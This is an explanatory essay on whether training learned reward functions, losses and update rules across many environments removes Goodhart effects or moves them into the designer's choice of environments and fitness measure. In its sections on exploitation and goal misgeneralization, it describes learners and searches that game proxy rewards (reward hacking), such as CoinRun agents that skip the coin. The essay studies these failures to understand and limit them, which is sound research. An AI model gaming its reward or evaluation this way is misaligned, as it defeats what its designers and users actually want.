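# Does diverse meta-training remove Goodhart effects from learned objectives, or move them to the choice of training distribution?

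## Learned objectives and the question about their training distribution

A learned objective is a reward function, loss function or update rule found by automated search and then used to train other AI systems. For most of the history of machine learning, researchers wrote these by hand. The idea of searching for them has roots in 1980s work on "learning to learn", and *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the practice as growing in popularity.

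The search tries out candidate objectives on a set of training environments and keeps those that produce good learners. It can settle on an objective with an unintended flaw, and learners trained under that objective may then learn the wrong behaviour. The usual precaution is to use many learners and many environments, including some chosen because they are hard. People disagree about whether this removes the flaw or moves it into two choices that the designer still makes by hand, which environments to train on and which score should guide the search.

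### Rewards, policies, losses and update rules

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, which might be a maze, a video game or a simulated robot arm, and takes an action. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions. Gershman (2025), in *Subjective functions*, writes this as π(a|s), the probability of choosing action a in state s. A reward function assigns a number to what happens, and the agent learns to collect as much reward as it can over time. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) point out in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* that the theory of reinforcement learning requires only that these numbers stay within bounds, and doesn't explain where they come from.

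In a modern agent, the policy is a neural network with many adjustable parameters, written θ, and training means changing θ. The standard training method requires a quantity whose slope with respect to θ a computer can calculate, and total reward has no such slope. Researchers therefore write a loss function that does have one, and train the network to minimize it. This means that even a hand-written loss is a proxy for total reward. In their survey *Automated Reinforcement Learning (AutoRL)*, Parker-Holder, Rajan and colleagues (2022) credit many of the advances in deep reinforcement learning to better proxies of this kind.

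An update rule is the full procedure that turns the agent's experience into a change in θ. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as an executable training procedure built around a loss function. When the network and the training loop are fixed, each distinct update rule is a distinct learning algorithm.

Researchers have searched for all of these. Singh and colleagues searched for reward functions. *Meta-Learning via Learned Loss* (2019) replaced the ordinary hand-written loss with a neural network, which performed better on both the task used in the search and new test tasks. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020), from DeepMind, learned an entire update rule, as did the company's later DiscoRL project. In *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization* (2026), a language model acting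 as an "Objective Agent" writes proxy objectives as code, and these guide a search for better algorithms.

### Two nested loops

The inner loop trains one learner under the current objective, and the outer loop changes the objective according to how well the trained learners perform. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the inner loop as running over the examples of a single task and the outer loop as running over a set of tasks.

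For example, in Google Research's *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a program mutates candidate loss functions, trains agents with them and keeps the best functions. The researchers started from human-designed algorithms, kept a population of about 300, and got good loss functions after 20,000 to 50,000 mutations, or about three days of computing. They then ran a meta-test, which evaluates the best loss function on environments that were not used in the search.

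Write η (eta) for the learned objective, e for an environment and θ₀ for the parameters of a learner before training. The outer problem is then

$$\eta^{*}=\arg\max_{\eta}\;\mathbb{E}_{e\sim p(e)}\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta_0\sim p(\theta_0)}\big[F(\theta_N,e)\big].$$

In the formula, a learner starts at θ₀ and becomes θ_N after N updates in environment e under the objective η. The fitness function F scores the trained learner, and this score is averaged over environments drawn from p(e) and initial learners drawn from p(θ₀). The best objective is the η with the highest average. Oh and colleagues use this formula with the trained agent's expected reward as the fitness. Singh and colleagues use a slightly different F, which scores the learner's whole history, so poor early performance counts against the objective.

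Nobody can compute these averages exactly. Singh and colleagues estimated theirs by sampling. They drew an environment, ran a new learner in it for its whole lifetime, and computed the learner's fitness. They did this N times and took the mean. The search therefore maximizes a sample average, which may differ a good deal from the true average when N is small.

The best η can look nothing like F. A reward can help by giving credit for intermediate steps that fitness ignores, and Singh and colleagues found that such rewards could do much better than rewards based on fitness alone. This is a large part of the appeal of learned objectives, but it also makes them hard to check by eye, since a strange-looking reward may be a useful hint or a mistake.

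The formula takes three things as given: the meta-distribution p(e), which fixes the environments and their weights; F; and the class of learners, meaning their architecture, their starting parameters and whatever part of their learning algorithm η does not control. Singh and colleagues state that they "directly specify" all three, and the search begins only after that. A designer also chooses what form η may take and how long to search, but the dispute does not depend on those choices. The mathematics barely limits what can be specified. According to *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the task distribution can in principle be defined over any set of tasks. Parker-Holder and colleagues allow it to consist of a single environment, and they allow F to measure something quite different from the inner-loop reward, such as how fast the finished policy runs.

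One symptom of a careless choice of p(e) is meta-overfitting, where the learned objective works well on the environments used in the search and worse on others. *Practical tradeoffs between memory, compute, and performance in learned optimizers* (2022) gives an example outside reinforcement learning, in learned update rules for training neural networks. Two of these rules at first improved on both the task they were meta-trained on and held-out tasks, and passed the baselines on both, but then overfitted to the meta-training task. Hand-designed optimizers showed the same weakness when tuned on one task and moved to another, so the problem is not limited to automated search.

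### Goodhart's law and its variants

This kind of problem is generally called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to break down once people use them for control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, give a more precise definition. Someone has a goal G but can only act on a proxy M, and a Goodhart effect occurs when optimization makes the statistical relationship between M and G collapse. Their paper describes four ways this can happen.

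Regressional Goodhart is an ordinary statistical effect. If the measure M equals the goal G plus noise, selecting for high M also selects for high noise. The top scorer on a single exam is probably a good student and probably also had a lucky day. This happens with any inexact measure. Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection moves into a region where the old relationship between M and G no longer holds. For instance, some wind gauges read too low above the speed they were built for, so measured wind may track storm damage in ordinary weather but not in the worst storms.

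In causal Goodhart, acting on the proxy changes the relationship between the proxy and the goal. For example, if a developer uses wind-speed data to place many windmills, the windmills will slow the wind. Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals. The usual example is a possibly apocryphal story about colonial India, where the British authorities paid for dead cobras and some people began breeding cobras for the money.

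The forum post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* criticizes this scheme's "adversarial" category as too broad to be much use and its "regressional" category as not feeling like something the original law was about. The second criticism is probably fair historically, but the regressional variant matters a lot for learned objectives, because a search that compares thousands of candidates on a few environments will tend to pick one that was lucky in which environments were drawn.

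In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) tested how often optimizing a proxy backfires, using small artificial environments such as grids, trees and randomly generated worlds. They drew a true reward at random, made a series of proxies increasingly different from it, and trained policies on the proxies under increasing optimization pressure. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell.

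The result also has a geometric explanation. A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state, and the possible policies in a given environment form a solid with flat faces. A reward is a direction in that space. Moving in the proxy's direction raises the true reward as long as the two directions are less than 90 degrees apart. At a face of the solid, however, the path has to turn along the face, and the new direction may lead away from the true reward. The path turns more often as optimization pressure increases. The 19.3% depends on how the experimenters made their proxies, so it is weak evidence of how often an objective found by search would fail. The shape of the curve does carry over, because early gains on a proxy are no evidence of what happens later.

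The effect of further optimization depends on the proxy's errors. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes a weak regime, in which further optimization becomes useless, from a strong one, in which it does harm. The strong regime occurs when extreme errors are common enough relative to extreme values of the goal.

An agent exploits a hand-written reward when it collects reward without doing what the designer wanted. With a learned objective, exploitation can happen in two places because there are two optimizers. In the inner loop, a learner may score well on η through behaviour that scores badly on F. The outer loop can correct this, at least in the environments it samples, because it selects against any η whose learners end up with low fitness. In the outer loop, the search may find an η that earns high fitness by relying on some accident of the training environments, or on something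 that F was not meant to reward. Nothing inside the procedure corrects this, because the procedure selects for high average fitness.

This kind of exploitation, also called reward hacking, does not require bad intent. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) treats it as a property of the evaluator, not of the agents, and ties optimization pressure to how aggressively a system searches against that evaluator. A loss function that emerges from random mutation has no goals, so the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law barely applies to it. That variant could become more relevant when a capable model does the searching or learning.

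### Removal or relocation

Suppose every maze in the training set has its exit in the top right corner. A learned reward for moving up and to the right will get excellent fitness, but it will be useless in most other mazes. If the exit is instead placed at random in each maze, that reward will no longer work on average, and the search will select a more sensible one, such as a reward for reaching squares the agent has not visited.

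Drawing features of the environment at random like this is called domain randomization. Training with a population of different learners has a similar effect, because an objective that relies on the quirks of one network architecture will fail on the others. An adversarial curriculum goes further by choosing training environments where the current learner or objective does badly. On the removal view, an objective that has to work across enough varied environments and learners has no common flaw left to exploit, because any trick that raises fitness in some of them lowers it in the rest.

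This argument is reasonable and agrees with experience of neural networks in general. *Just Ask for Generalization* (2021) argues that how well a model generalizes depends directly on how fast one can push diverse data into a large enough model. *Broadening the training set for alignment* applies the same idea to ethical judgement in AI systems. It calls broader training a "classic and obvious approach" but warns that it could backfire if it amounts to lying to a highly intelligent system. Both essays are about models, however, and a model may train on millions of examples where an outer loop has only a few dozen environments. Oh and colleagues offer more direct support. They meta-trained their update rule only on toy problems, and its performance on Atari video games improved quickly as they added training environments. They concluded that a general-purpose algorithm might be feasible with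 a larger set.

On the relocation view, all this is true but irrelevant, because the search has fitted the objective to p(e) and F, which are proxies too. The reward for visiting new squares works well in mazes where exploring is safe. If every training maze is safe, shuffling the exits won't reveal that the same reward works badly in a maze with pits. And if F counts only whether the agent got out, the search won't select against objectives that lead the agent to break things on the way, no matter how many mazes it samples.

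The internet forum post *Half-baked alignment idea* proposes "training to generalize". A language model trains on simple English text and is then graded, with no further training, on how well it predicts difficult English text. The same is done in French, Korean, Arabic and other languages, using the grades to update a separate set of "meta-level" parameters, until the model can go from simple Hindi to advanced Hindi that it has never seen. This whole process is then treated as one example, and further layers are stacked on top with games, images and eventually computer code.

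One commenter replied that this "kicks the problem up a level", since everything now depends on whether the system will generalize to the types of shift it has seen. The proposer agreed that this was an issue and guessed that the bias might be less bad at the higher level, adding "but I have no idea". The original post similarly concedes that even an arbitrarily smart system almost certainly couldn't write coherent Mandarin after training on English alone, because the English text doesn't contain the meanings of the characters.

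Gershman remarks, in a point that bears particularly on F, that a system free to choose its own loss might make it vacuous, for instance by giving every output the maximum reward. Researchers who learn losses prevent this by tying the outer loop to some objective measure of task performance. Better engineering will therefore not remove the need for an outside measure, because it keeps the learned objective from being empty. Any error in that measure, however, passes into the learned objective. Gershman does not argue that such measures are usually bad, and a designer who can reliably recognise success may have little to fear from such errors.

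Oh and colleagues' results are good evidence that diverse meta-training removes Goodhart effects, but they also describe how these effects could move to the choice of training distribution. They write that if their approach succeeds, researchers may turn from developing algorithms by hand to "building a proper set of environments", and the resulting algorithm may capture unintended bias in that set. They thought the risk was small for their own method because rewards were the only domain-specific information it received. The move could still be worthwhile, since assembling a decent set of environments may well be easier than writing a decent update rule.

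Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on which of three kinds of loss remains. The sampling gap is the loss from searching over too few draws from p(e). The coverage gap arises because p(e) omits or underweights situations that learners meet in use. The measurement gap arises because F scores the wrong thing in every environment.

*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats the sampling gap and the coverage gap separately, with one error term for new tasks from the training distribution and another for tasks from a different target distribution. Neither side disputes that more draws from the same p(e) shrink the sampling gap. The view that diverse meta-training removes Goodhart effects also requires that a wide enough p(e) closes the coverage gap and that F was right from the start.

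## What more training environments can and cannot guarantee

Suppose a search has narrowed its candidates to two learned objectives, P and T. Learners trained under P reach a fitness of 1.0 in ordinary environments and 0 in separating environments, where pursuing P's proxy doesn't achieve the designer's goal. Learners trained under T reach 0.97 in both. In the maze example, P could be the reward for visiting new squares, and the separating environments could be mazes with pits. T could be a more cautious reward that slows learners slightly in every maze. The designer would prefer T, but doesn't know which environments are separating, or that any exist.

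### Drawing more environments

If separating environments make up 2% of the meta-distribution, the chance that n independent draws include none is 0.98ⁿ, which is 0.82 for 10 draws, 0.36 for 50 and 0.05 for 150. When a search draws only ordinary environments, P scores 1.0 and T scores 0.97, so the search picks P.

Drawing one separating environment may not be enough to change this, because the search compares averages. In a sample of 10, a single one lowers P's average to 0.90, and T wins. In a sample of 50 it takes two, and in a sample of 150 it takes five. The chance that the search picks T therefore depends on both the sample size and the share of separating environments:

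| Environments drawn | Chance of no separating environment (2% share) | Chance of picking T (2% share) | Chance of picking T (5% share) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.72 |
| 150 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.87 |
| 1,000 | under 0.001 | 0.01 | over 0.99 |

When separating environments make up 2% of the distribution, a large sample makes the search almost certain to pick the wrong objective, P, because P's true average is 0.98 and T's is 0.97. T scores higher in some smaller samples only by luck. T has the higher true average only when separating environments make up more than 3% of the distribution. At 5%, drawing more environments makes the search more likely to pick T, as the removal view predicts.

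The classic theory of learning from a sample of tasks comes from Baxter (2000), in *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning*. Baxter's learner uses several tasks to choose a hypothesis space, which is the set of solutions it will consider on later tasks. This choice resembles a learned objective, because the learner makes it once and it then shapes all later learning. The theorem assumes that tasks come independently from one fixed distribution Q, that the loss is bounded (between 0 and 1, say), and that the family of available spaces has finite capacity, meaning roughly a limited number of substantially different choices. Given enough tasks and enough examples of each, then with probability at least 1 − δ every space H in the family satisfies

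$$\mathrm{er}_Q(H)\;\le\;\hat{\mathrm{er}}_z(H)+\varepsilon .$$

The left side is the expected loss on a new task from Q, and the right side is the average loss on the sampled tasks plus a margin ε. The bound holds for all candidates at once, including the one with the lowest average loss on the sample. It therefore directly addresses regressional Goodhart, where the selected candidate did best partly because of which tasks happened to be sampled.

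The required number of tasks grows with 1/ε² and with the logarithm of the capacity. Baxter's constants are very conservative. For two candidates, a margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 148,000 tasks. If the designer can measure fitness exactly in each environment, the simpler Hoeffding's inequality gives 185 environments for two candidates and 691 for 50,000 candidates fixed in advance. An evolutionary search needs more, because it uses earlier scores to generate later candidates. Even then, a margin of 0.1 is ten times the difference between P and T.

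P fully satisfies Baxter's guarantee. The guarantee covers only the average over Q, and Baxter points out that it allows very bad results on some tasks. The only limit is that the chance of a loss of γ or more is at most the average loss divided by γ. P's average loss is 0.02, so at most 2% of tasks can have a loss of 1, and exactly 2% do. The theorem also assumes ordinary supervised learning and a learner that finds the best solution in its space, which a reinforcement learning run may fail to do. More important for the dispute, it assumes that new tasks come from the same Q.

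### A different mix in use

Now suppose that 30% of the situations learners meet in use are separating. P's score falls to 0.70, while T's stays at 0.97. To see where the loss comes from, keep p for the meta-distribution and F for fitness, and let q be the distribution of situations in use and G the score that the designer actually cares about. For an objective η, write Ĵ for its average fitness in the search sample and J for a true average, with subscripts for the distribution and the score. Then

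$$\hat J(\eta)-J_{q,G}(\eta)=\underbrace{\hat J(\eta)-J_{p,F}(\eta)}_{\text{sampling gap}}+\underbrace{J_{p,F}(\eta)-J_{q,F}(\eta)}_{\text{coverage gap}}+\underbrace{J_{q,F}(\eta)-J_{q,G}(\eta)}_{\text{measurement gap}} .$$

The intermediate terms cancel, so this holds for any objective, however the search found it. In a search whose 50 draws all happened to be ordinary, P scored 1.0, but it scores 0.70 in use. The drop of 0.30 consists of a sampling gap of 0.02, a coverage gap of 0.28 and a measurement gap of zero. For T, all three gaps are zero.

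More draws from p shrink only the sampling gap. For scores between 0 and 1, the coverage gap can't exceed the total variation distance between p and q, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of environments. Here that distance is 0.28, so P loses as much as the bound allows. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* breaks the shift down into differences in the starting states, in how the environment responds to actions, and in the rewards. Designers can use such bounds to see what could go wrong, but calculating them requires knowing q, which designers usually don't.

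More variety from the wrong distribution can do harm. In *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) derived an exact formula for the error of a simplified neural network that learns to solve linear regression problems from examples. They let the training and test problems favour different directions. Adding distinct training problems reduced the test error when the two sets were well aligned, but when they were badly aligned, the error could rise with every problem added. The table shows the same pattern at a 2% share, where going from 50 draws to 1,000 nearly eliminates T. Letey and colleagues also found that the best training distribution sometimes differs from the test distribution, so copying q exactly may not be the best choice either.

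### Averages and worst cases

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) is the closest formal match to the P and T example. It studies policies rather than learned objectives, but it addresses the same problem, in which a proxy goal and a true goal agree in most training levels and disagree in most levels met later. Suppose a share α of training levels distinguishes the two goals, and training stops at any policy whose average score is within ε of the best. The paper proves that if α is no larger than ε, training may stop at a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly.

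In their result, the failure comes from imperfect optimization. The policy in their main model can observe which level it is in, so some policy does best in every level, and an exact search would find it. The P and T example is a harder case because neither objective is best in both kinds of environment. If the search could also find an objective that scored 1.0 in ordinary environments and 0.97 in separating ones, that objective would average 0.9994 and beat P at any share of separating environments above zero. The removal view is therefore stronger when the class of objectives includes one that avoids the trade-off, although the search still has to detect an advantage of about 0.02.

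In practice, the share of training levels that must distinguish the proxy from the intended goal varies. Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three grid worlds, including one where a mouse must find cheese that usually lies in the corner of a maze. When training levels were drawn at random from a fixed distribution, agents in two of the three worlds pursued the proxy until about 10% of levels distinguished the goals. In the third world, 1% was enough. A similar effect occurs in CoinRun, a video game whose coin normally lies at the right-hand end of the level, so agents learn to run to the end and ignore the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that agents did this less often as more training levels had the coin in a random place, and that randomizing the coin in 2% of training levels was enough to prevent it.

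*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports an even more encouraging result. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect it anywhere in the level. However, moving a coin is a mild change, and the game rewarded the intended behavior throughout.

A designer can also minimize worst-case regret instead of maximizing the average score, where regret is the best achievable score on an environment minus the score achieved. P's regret is 0 in ordinary environments and 0.97 in separating ones, while T's is 0.03 and 0. T has the lower worst-case regret, so the designer chooses T whether separating environments make up 30% of the distribution or one in a million. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove the corresponding result for policies: any policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best average score under every later mix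 of the same levels. For P and T the guarantee is weaker by 0.03, because no candidate has zero regret everywhere.

Using regret instead of the raw score matters because if one maze has no way out, every learner scores 0 there, and P and T have the same worst score. Both have zero regret in that maze, so it doesn't affect a comparison of their worst regret. Practical methods have to estimate the best achievable score, and the estimate can be wrong. Also, if separating environments really are one in a million and failing in them is harmless, choosing T gives up 0.03 in nearly every environment for almost no benefit.

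Minimizing regret removes the need to choose weights, but someone still has to choose the set of environments. If the set contains no separating environment, P's worst regret is zero and T's is 0.03, so the method selects P. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly assume that training can reach the levels that distinguish the goals. They also assume that the reward is reliable in those levels, and warn that real reward functions may be wrong in such corner cases.

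Suppose F is wrong, and P's exploit scores 1.0 everywhere. P's measured average is then 1.0 under every possible distribution and its measured regret is zero in every environment, so no choice of environments will make the search select T. In the formula above, the sampling and coverage gaps are zero, and the whole drop from 1.0 to 0.70 is a measurement gap. The choice of environments can still help if the error affects only some of them. If F catches the exploit in half of the separating environments, the search selects T once these make up more than 6% of the distribution.

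### When the exploit is hard to learn

The arithmetic so far is for a search that finds whatever scores best. Real training often doesn't find it, and the best evidence for the removal view comes from such cases. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers, the kind of neural network used in modern language models, on linear regression problems. In each problem, a hidden vector of eight numbers turned inputs into outputs, with some noise. The network received up to 16 examples and had to predict each output from the pairs before it. Its parameters stayed fixed during this process, so it had to work out the hidden vector from the examples alone, an ability called in-context learning. Training such a network is a kind of outer loop that produces a learning procedure.

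The training problems reused a fixed set of hidden vectors. The best possible strategy in training is to memorize this set and work out which vector produced the current examples, but this strategy does badly on new vectors. Ridge regression, a standard statistical method, does best on new vectors but slightly worse than memorizing in training. Memorizing therefore corresponds to P, and ridge regression to T.

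With up to about 64 vectors, the networks memorized them. Below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 vectors, training on more examples per vector moved the networks towards memorizing. Above it, more examples moved them towards ridge regression, even though memorizing would have given a lower training loss. The threshold only about doubled each time the researchers doubled the length of the vectors, while the space of possible vectors grew exponentially.

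Here, diversity prevented an exploit that the training objective rewarded. But Raventós and colleagues drew the training vectors from the same bell-shaped distribution as the test vectors, so the added diversity closed a sampling gap. The experiment provides little evidence about what happens when the training distribution leaves something out.

Later findings differ on how long the protection lasts. Raventós and colleagues trained small networks four times longer and found the same threshold. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, studied three kinds of problem and found that, at medium diversity, networks first learned the general method and later switched to memorizing. The delay before the switch grew more than proportionally with the number of tasks. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning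 in transformers*, found evidence of two thresholds in networks that predict random sequences. The general method is temporary between the thresholds but appears to last indefinitely above the higher one, probably because the network can't store and retrieve so many separate processes.

Cagnetta and Christensen (2026) report a theoretical result consistent with this in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*. They analysed documents made from a fixed number of topics, each with its own word frequencies. With unlimited data and training, a sufficiently expressive network must specialise in those topics. It does so once the amount of training text is large compared with the number of topics times the vocabulary size. The amount of text needed for the general method does not depend on the number of topics, so adding topics lengthens the period in which the general method prevails.

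The protection thus seems to depend on having enough diversity relative to the network's capacity and training. For learned objectives, it could be strong or weak depending on the objective's size. A loss function with a few dozen operations has little room to memorize environments, even if the search uses only 30, whereas a large neural network used as an update rule has plenty of room. If a designer makes the search more powerful without adding environments, the protection is likely to weaken.

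Diversity can close some coverage gaps too. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) repeated the regression experiment with hidden vectors drawn only from a cap around one pole of a sphere. Once the cap extended about 120 degrees from the pole, or 135 degrees with noisy data, the networks did about equally well across the whole sphere. The ideal statistical method for the training distribution can't do this, because it rules out vectors outside the cap.

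But a cap of 120 degrees covers 75% of the sphere's surface in three dimensions and about 94% in the ten dimensions of the main experiment. Every problem was also linear, whether inside the cap or outside it. Goddard and colleagues list other changes under which earlier researchers saw transformers fail, such as a different distribution of inputs or a different kind of relationship between inputs and outputs. A maze with pits may be more like one of these changes than like moving to a new part of the same sphere.

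### Specializing to known tasks

A similar problem arises when a person or company does the optimizing. Truong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Evaluation*, model an evaluator who scores AI systems and a developer who wants a high score. The model excludes the usual worry about such tests, that questions leak into the training data, by defining each task's score as the system's true accuracy on a whole population of questions. The developer can still gain by concentrating on the kinds of task the evaluator is known to use.

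Their first theorem is that no fixed, published selection is always safe if the evaluator doesn't know all the relevant tasks. For any such selection, there is some set of tasks, weighted by importance to society, for which the developer's best system is not society's best. A particular benchmark may still work well, because the theorem only shows that such cases exist. In the running example, a developer who knows that 2% of the evaluation is separating will choose P and score 0.98 without cheating, while users will get 0.70.

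Truong and colleagues recommend testing on tasks drawn at random and kept secret beforehand. The loss to society is then at most 4B times the total variation distance between society's weights and the developer's beliefs about the test, where B is the largest difference that the choice of system can make on any task. For P and T this bound is about 1.09, more than anyone could lose, so it is useful only when the developer's beliefs are already close to society's weights. Secrecy leads the developer to spread effort over more tasks if the developer knows of tasks that the evaluator doesn't and thinks they might appear. A program that mutates loss functions has no such beliefs, so hiding environments from it makes the later test cleaner but doesn't lead it to prepare for pits. A human team or a capable language model running the search might prepare for them.

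Keeping the tasks secret also protects less as more of them are revealed. If the evaluator reveals k tasks in each round, then after t rounds the bound on the loss is proportional to kt/(kt + N), where N is the total number of tasks. With 400 tasks and eight revealed per round, this fraction reaches one half after 50 rounds. Revealing fewer tasks per round slows this growth but makes each score noisier.

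### Whether relocation is progress

Defenders of diverse meta-training can accept that it moves Goodhart effects to the choice of training distribution and still argue that the move is worthwhile. A designer can inspect a distribution, widen it and check the result on held-out cases, which may be easier than finding a flaw in a learned objective.

The reply is probably weakest on inspection, because training environments aren't always easier to inspect than learned objectives. A person can look at 30 mazes and notice that none has a pit, whereas a reward stored in thousands of network weights is unreadable. But a discovered loss function may be a one-line formula, and a maze generator may be a long program whose mazes nobody looks at. Inspectors also have to think of pits before they can notice that the mazes have none.

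Widening is more promising, because the designer doesn't have to get the distribution right. Replacing a tenth of the training environments with cases from actual use raises the separating share from 2% to 4.8%, and with enough draws the search then picks T. Any share between 3% and 100% gives the same result, so the weights can be far off without changing which of the two objectives the search picks. The designer must still be able to build or simulate the missing environments and score them correctly.

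The value of held-out cases depends on where they come from. Ten new environments from the original meta-distribution have an 18% chance of including a separating one, while ten cases from actual use have a 97% chance, and P's score of 0 would be hard to overlook. A meta-test on more environments from the same generator therefore tests for the sampling gap well enough but is poor at detecting the coverage gap. Repeated use weakens any held-out set, because designers who keep adjusting a search until it passes are also optimizing for that set.

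Rare failures are much harder to find. To be 95% confident that fewer than 3% of situations are separating, a designer needs 99 independent cases from actual use without a failure. To be equally confident that fewer than one in 10,000 are, the designer needs about 30,000. If a single failure would be a disaster, a worst-case method over a deliberately broad set of environments makes more sense than testing on held-out cases, which builds confidence slowly.

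Truong and colleagues formalize the reply. Their evaluator keeps correcting the test distribution using incident reports, audits of test coverage, and comparisons of how rankings change with the choice of tasks. They assume that the evaluator discovers a missing kind of task with a probability proportional to how badly the tests underweight it. Under this assumption, the part of the loss due to the original mistake shrinks by a constant factor each round, leaving some error from the randomness of the discoveries. They also ran a simulation based on 48 AI models' answers to a multiple-choice test. Without correction, the loss kept growing over 200 rounds. With correction, it rose and then fell, though it was small throughout.

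The argument depends mostly on the assumption about discovery. That assumption is reasonable when failures are visible, common enough to produce complaints and mild enough to survive, and when someone reruns the search afterwards. It is doubtful when users don't notice the harm or when the first failure can't be undone. It also fails if using the objective keeps changing the situations that learners meet, because each correction then addresses situations that have already changed. Even willing evaluators can be slow. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a collection of language model tests, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years while researchers produced hundreds annually.

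None of this helps with the measurement gap, because the same faulty F scores the wider distribution and every held-out case. Finding the error requires a second measure of success without that error, such as a person who watches the agent and sees what it breaks. Adding more evaluators is not enough if they share the error.

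## Reward functions searched over a set of environments

P and T are hypothetical, but in 2009 Singh and colleagues ran a real search of this kind, small enough to follow in full, in a simulated world called Hungry-Thirsty. Later researchers used the same world to test how well a reward found with one learner works for others.

### Food, water and 3,240 rewards

Hungry-Thirsty is a grid of 36 squares, divided by walls into four rooms joined by gaps. One corner holds food and another holds water. At each step the agent can move, eat or drink. It can eat only at the food and only if it isn't thirsty. Eating relieves hunger for one step. Drinking relieves thirst, but at every later step thirst has a 10% chance of returning. Fitness is the number of steps the agent spends not hungry. Drinking doesn't add to fitness directly, but an agent that never drinks soon becomes too thirsty to eat.

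Food and water can occupy the corners in 12 ways. Each environment has one of these layouts, fixed for the agent's whole life of 75,000 steps. The rules about hunger and thirst are the same in every environment.

The agent uses Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of estimates. The entry Q(s, a) estimates how much reward will follow if the agent takes action a in state s, where the state consists of its position, hunger and thirst. After each step the agent adjusts one entry:

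$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[r+\gamma\max_{b}Q(s',b)\big].$$

Here r is the reward and s′ is the new state. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and the discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes acts at random.

Each candidate reward assigned a number between −1 and 1 to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 candidates. They estimated each one's average fitness at several learning rates and amounts of random action, and used the highest average as its score.

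The winning reward was −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for hungry but not thirsty, 1.0 for fed but thirsty, and 0.5 for fed and not thirsty. A reward based on fitness alone must give the two hungry states the same value. The winning reward penalizes thirst by an extra 0.04 per step while the agent is hungry, and agents trained on it learned to walk back and forth between water and food. Every reward that beat the best fitness-based one penalized thirst, and only a narrow range of penalties around 0.04 worked well. Some other rewards kept agents from being thirsty far more of the time, but rewarded this so much that the agents didn't eat enough.

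The winning reward function also gives twice as much reward for being fed and thirsty as for being fed and not thirsty, which looks like a bad incentive. Singh and colleagues left the fed states out of their analysis of thirst because agents were so rarely in them. The relative size of those two rewards therefore probably had little effect on fitness, so selecting for fitness would have done little to correct it.

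The small negative numbers probably help for a different reason. The agent's estimates start near zero. If every hungry step gives a negative reward, the actions it has tried soon look worse than the ones it hasn't, so it explores. Singh and colleagues suggest that the simplest fitness-based reward, which is positive when the agent is fed and zero otherwise, did very poorly because it lacks this effect. The effect also depends on where the estimates start. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of −0.05 on every step has a discounted total of −5, so it wouldn't encourage exploration in an agent whose estimates started at −5.

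This experiment has almost none of the usual problems. Fitness measures exactly what the designer wants. A search that samples a hundred environments will almost certainly include all 12 layouts. No candidate can exploit the position of the food, because the designers allowed the reward to depend only on hunger and thirst. The variety of layouts contributes nothing to that last protection.

The rules could still change. In an environment where thirsty agents could eat, the penalty for thirst would send them to the water needlessly. A footnote in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) shows how much one such rule can matter. In another of the paper's environments, agents get food by opening boxes in two corners of the grid, and an open box has a 10% chance of closing at each step. The search tried 54,000 rewards and picked one that encouraged opening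 boxes. Agents learned to run between the two boxes, even in a version with no food for the first half of their lives. The researchers had chosen the 10% by experiment so that this behavior would be worthwhile. An open box takes ten steps to close on average, which is longer than the average walk between boxes. If boxes closed much sooner, waiting beside one would be better, and the search would probably have picked a different reward.

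### Rewards that compensate for a limited learner

Singh and colleagues define an optimal reward relative to a fitness function, a distribution of environments and a particular agent. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, a doctoral thesis supervised by Singh and Lewis, explains why the agent matters. An agent with unlimited ability to plan and learn would do as well as possible if the designer gave it the true goal as its reward. A different reward can therefore help only by making up for a limit in the agent's ability to plan or learn.

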